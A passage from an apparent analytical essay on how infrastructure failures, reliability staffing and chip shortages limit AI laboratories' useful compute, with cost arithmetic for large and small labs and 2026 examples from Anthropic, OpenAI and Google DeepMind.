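Failures can also become more frequent as the number of jobs grows. In the earlier example, where one launch in 1,000 takes down a shared service for an hour, availability is 96% when agents try to launch 1,000 jobs a day. If attempted launches tripled every year and nothing else improved, availability would fall to 50% in about three years, and perfect reliability would then be worth as much as doubling all the laboratory's resources.

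Bad operations also weaken judgement, because a faulty grading program can make a successful experiment look like a failure. The table includes the chips wasted on such an experiment but not the improvement the laboratory misses as a result.

### Why the losses may stay small

Improving reliability can recover only the compute that a laboratory loses to failures. If failures waste 5% of its compute, eliminating them all would give it about 5.3% more useful compute. After that, the laboratory could still add chips and improve its choice of experiments.

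Many operational limits also take fairly little effort to remove. A team of seven at Anthropic replaced the company's code host in five months, and in the example above, splitting a cluster in two doubles the number of launches it can survive. New chips, by contrast, need factories and power stations, and Anthropic names chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion as possible limits on the whole field.

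Agents are also taking over some of the repair work. OpenAI reports that its coding agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels have fallen too. This is good evidence that researchers need less help, but most of it concerns their own experiments rather than failures of a whole cluster.

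Staffing is mixed evidence on whether reliability is the main limit on AI research. On The Prodcast, Yates says Google DeepMind has about 6,000 people and his reliability team has about five. Other Google teams run much of the underlying infrastructure, but a laboratory that thought reliability was its main limit would probably hire more than five people for it. Yates's explanation is that people tend not to notice a reliability team when it does its job well. He says managers offer him more staff after an outage, when they have just seen the effects.

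### Broken chips and missing chips

To a researcher, 1,000 chips that work 95% of the time are much like 950 perfect ones. When DeepMind holds chips for up to an hour while a large job restarts, the researchers waiting for them experience a shortage of compute, though a failure caused it. A laboratory can shorten the wait by speeding up restarts or by buying more chips.

A laboratory may get more for its money by addressing a smaller limit than a larger one. If it spends $10 billion a year on compute, a 5% loss comes to $500 million. If 50 engineers at $1 million each could recover a fifth of that loss, they would save $100 million at a cost of $50 million. Hiring them would be a better use of money than buying chips, even though it would raise usable compute by only about 1%.

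A shortage of chips also makes failures worse, because a laboratory with no idle machines to take over a crashed job has to stop another job to make room for it.

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 show that the effect of a stoppage depends heavily on which part stops. In the week after the restrictions on Astra began on 7 August, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. The GPUs stayed in use, though the substitute work may have been less valuable.

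The July shutdown of the service that runs agents' code was harder to work around. Researchers could switch to another model in August, but all the models needed this service, and in July there was no ready substitute for it. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions, and more chips wouldn't have helped.

### Smaller laboratories that rent

A small laboratory has fewer failures to deal with. Yates recalls that researchers used to work with a few dozen machines, or perhaps 100, and might agree aloud who would use which half. At the higher of Meta's two failure rates, 64 rented servers of eight GPUs each would have one failure every two and a half days. The failure wouldn't affect most experiments, and the cloud provider would replace the machine.

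Reliability engineering is also harder to justify at this size. If failures waste 5% of compute and an engineer costing $500,000 a year could prevent half of that, hiring the engineer saves money only if the laboratory spends more than $20 million a year on compute. Below that, it makes sense to tolerate a higher failure rate than Google or Meta would accept.

The main operational risk for a small laboratory is a failure that stops all its work. If the laboratory has only one compute provider, it can't move jobs to another cluster or make repairs itself during an outage. It also can't give its own agents priority over other customers when a public model service is full. A second model provider is a fairly cheap precaution. A second cluster costs more because the laboratory has to keep its data and software ready in both places.

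Compute is likely to be a tighter limit than operational reliability. A small laboratory can rent as many chips as its budget allows at the market price, but it probably can't afford experiments near the size of the largest models. With 512 GPUs, it can run about 70 experiments a day of the size Amazon used. Choosing those experiments well probably matters more than preventing the failures that would ruin three or four of them.
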